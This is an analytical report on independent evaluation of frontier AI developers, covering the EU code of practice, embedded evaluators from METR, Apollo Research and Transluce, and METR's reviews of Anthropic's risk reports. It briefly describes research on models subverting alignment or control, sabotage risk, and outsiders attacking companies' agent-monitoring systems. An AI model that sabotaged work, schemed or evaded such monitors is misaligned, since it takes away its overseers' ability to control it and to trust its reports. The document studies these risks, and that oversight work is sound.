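Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in 2025, must adopt something close to the three lines. They have to assign responsibility for owning the most serious risks, for supporting and monitoring risk management, for overseeing it, and for assurance, meaning independent confirmation to the board or a similar body that the process is adequate. A head of internal audit could provide the assurance, supported by an audit function or its equivalent and by outsiders where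 appropriate. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for the core business that creates the risk, such as research or product development. OpenAI moved its safety teams under research in July 2026, so on a plain reading it would need to give that role to someone other than the executive who runs both.

The code also calls for qualified independent outsiders to evaluate a model, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can do without them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for a failed search is sensible in a field with few evaluators, but it gives a company that doesn't want outside evaluation a reason not to search hard. The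 code doesn't address whether the people who measure a hazard and the people who build the safeguards may share a manager.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, includes audit and internal challenge among its governance criteria. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic had the highest overall score, 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The overall scores also cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, so they are at best a rough guide to how well people inside the companies challenge hazard estimates.

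### Outsiders with desks in the building

Schuett wanted external audit to complement internal audit, not replace it, because outsiders lack context and usually see only a snapshot, and companies don't like to share secrets with them. This fairly described how outside evaluators worked with AI companies for several years. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 their tests covered areas such as cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. But a tester who receives a model shortly before its launch learns little about what happened to it earlier.

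The Hugging Face breach made this limitation obvious, because OpenAI had not released the model that broke in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught it. Many dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider can't learn about those by sending the model questions. Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluators, who work for an outside body but are based inside the developer, with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but that doesn't affect the argument about timing.

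In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies then agreed quite different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

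| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools | Within agreed limits, in a secure environment on site |
| People and time | Six METR staff, on a continuing basis | Varies: six people for four months from Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Assessments of the company's risks | A particular subject for each assessor |
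| Money | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens | METR has the same rule everywhere; OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

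(Tokens are the units of text in which companies sell the use of their models, so free tokens amount to free use.)

Both sets of terms are better than what METR had before. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the right to approve the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies assessed shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, but they also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presents the lack of a veto as the main news about the October arrangement. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives more weight to the redactions that Anthropic can still require. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less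 access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement disappointed people who had taken Altman's pledge literally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he thinks OpenAI picked four good organisations and deserves credit for acting voluntarily. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

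The scope of the work matters as much as the access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them during training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Both projects are valuable, and few outsiders have had the chance to check the quality of OpenAI's measurements, as Transluce will. But neither project would show whether OpenAI's biology leader had rated Heron correctly. At Anthropic, SecureBio's expertise is much closer to that question.

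OpenAI also agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. So if Apollo Research publishes nothing about a stage of training, readers can find out whether the team looked and found nothing or never had permission to look.

Short visits can still be useful, at least for testing safeguards. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did much the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The companies' own staff had presumably already looked for weaknesses, so the outsiders found in a few person-weeks some that the builders had missed. A successful attack is also easier to interpret than a borderline capability score, which two evaluators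 can argue about for weeks.

Embedding outsiders adds a security risk, since attackers could target each new person with access to unreleased models. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A second team inside the company would also need access to secrets, but it would work under the company's own security.

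### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large product of its work inside Anthropic. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Safety frameworks cover this danger, among others, because if a company's models do much of its research, their capabilities could grow faster than its safeguards.

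METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

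METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

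As with Sol, the answer depended on how the data were analysed, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. It offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

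Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so a reader with access to it might have disagreed with METR.

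In late November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". She called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

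The assessment still has some value despite the redactions, because it gives the public more than Anthropic's own claims. It adds the judgement of an organisation that saw the data and was free to disagree. But outsiders get much less from a redacted report than they got from METR on Sol, where they could see all three time horizons and choose between them.

It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, but its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, which made the same finding awkward. METR had less at stake either way than any team at Anthropic.

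### Reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own written arguments, which is closer to what an auditor does. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's case that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. It said at the time that its own practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026).

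In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

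METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR could reach a verdict because it could make separate measurements. A reviewer who could only read documents, or an internal auditor with no testers, would have had to stop at "not proven".

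METR's review of the next report found that the public version left out some of Anthropic's uncertainty. In the public version of this August report, Anthropic put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly be above two. METR used the private version's figures to work out that the speed-up would be 1.97 according to one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

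The public version contained nothing false, but its writer had to summarise an uncertain estimate close to a round number, and chose the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions. That could happen just as easily at a company with a fully independent measurement team, if someone else wrote the public summary. Separating the teams doesn't prevent this problem, but an outside reviewer who can read both versions could catch it.

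METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. A correction this late may improve the next report, but it can't give the builders an earlier start on safeguards. A sceptical measurement team inside Anthropic could have raised the same doubt in July.

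Anthropic chooses who reviews its Risk Reports, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so requiring their approval should make it harder for Anthropic to choose a lenient reviewer. But they can only consider the names Anthropic proposes. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random and sent other people to repeat some of the readings. The trust could get some of the same benefit by drawing up its own list of qualified reviewers and choosing from it, although few organisations could do this work.

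### How independent is METR?

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the officials that bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and makes several complaints. Gyges wrote this in September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges's other complaints concern staffing, money and power. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens that Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever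 it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the grant to RAND came with an understanding about where the money would go, but admits there is no proof.

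METR has partly answered this. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists a wide range of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a single $10 million grant probably has limited influence over it.

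The tokens are harder to dismiss as a threat to independence. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR could perhaps afford to pay for public models, but nobody can buy access to an unreleased one. Any organisation that exists to study the most advanced models depends on the companies that have them, and will know that it might not be invited again after a hostile report.

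METR's behaviour is better evidence of its independence than its policy is. It told Anthropic that the February report did not support its own conclusion, disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, and said publicly that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. An evaluator captured by the company it reviews would not usually do this. Yet METR agreed in each of its reviews of automated research that the risk was low. Either the risk was low or METR was stricter about the arguments than about the conclusions, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which until METR reviews a model that it considers dangerous.

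In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, getting acquainted with a client also made no significant difference to people's estimates. That is a little reassuring about friendship, but a few minutes of conversation is very different from years of friendship, so the result addresses only a small part of Gyges's complaint.

Gyges is right that METR can't do the job of a bank regulator, since it can't order Anthropic to do anything. But checking a hazard estimate takes less authority than regulating a company. METR's staff don't build Claude's safeguards or work for anyone who does, and a low estimate wouldn't save them any work. They are therefore in a better position than any team inside Anthropic to avoid letting the work of building safeguards bias the measurement. Their ties to the company matter more when the question is whether Anthropic should build such models at all.

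Staffing is the more serious objection. With six people, METR can examine only one or two subjects in depth, but Anthropic needs hazard estimates for biology, cyberattacks and automated research on every major model. METR will have to rely on Anthropic's own measurers for most of these estimates. If those measurers are biased, METR will correct only the estimates it has time to check, and readers may wrongly assume it has checked the others.

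It is also unclear how much any evaluator could verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science. She points out that companies rarely make safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike a financial auditor, who can rely on agreed rules, an auditor of a hazard estimate has to help invent the rules while applying them, which leaves room for the auditor's own preferences. Discussing the October arrangement with TechCrunch, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

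### Graded audits and government evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal for outside audits, sets out four levels of assurance to make clear how much trust a given check deserves. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, auditors continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

A scale like this would help readers because "independent" is now used for reviews based on anything from a week of questions to eleven weeks of internal data. METR's 2025 review would, by its own account, have fallen well short of the top level. A company could also use the levels to decide how much internal separation it needs. If auditors came once a year and examined one model, the company would still need its own measurers to be hard to influence. If auditors continuously checked every hazard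 estimate, it could more safely let its specialists both measure capabilities and build safeguards. No AI company appears to have continuous auditing like this yet, and few people could provide it.

Because a company can dismiss its evaluators, members of the US Congress have proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Their jobs would not depend on good relations with the developer, and the company could not end their access. The proposal is part of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of early December the draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start if it passed.

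A government that wants its country's companies to win an AI race might dislike a High rating as much as a product manager would, and an agency that has publicly warned about AI might be slow to accept a low one. The agency would also need people who understand both pathogens and language models, and would have to compete for them with METR, SecureBio and the developers themselves. Hiring them from a company's measurement team would improve the official check but worsen the first estimate, on which all the later checks rely.
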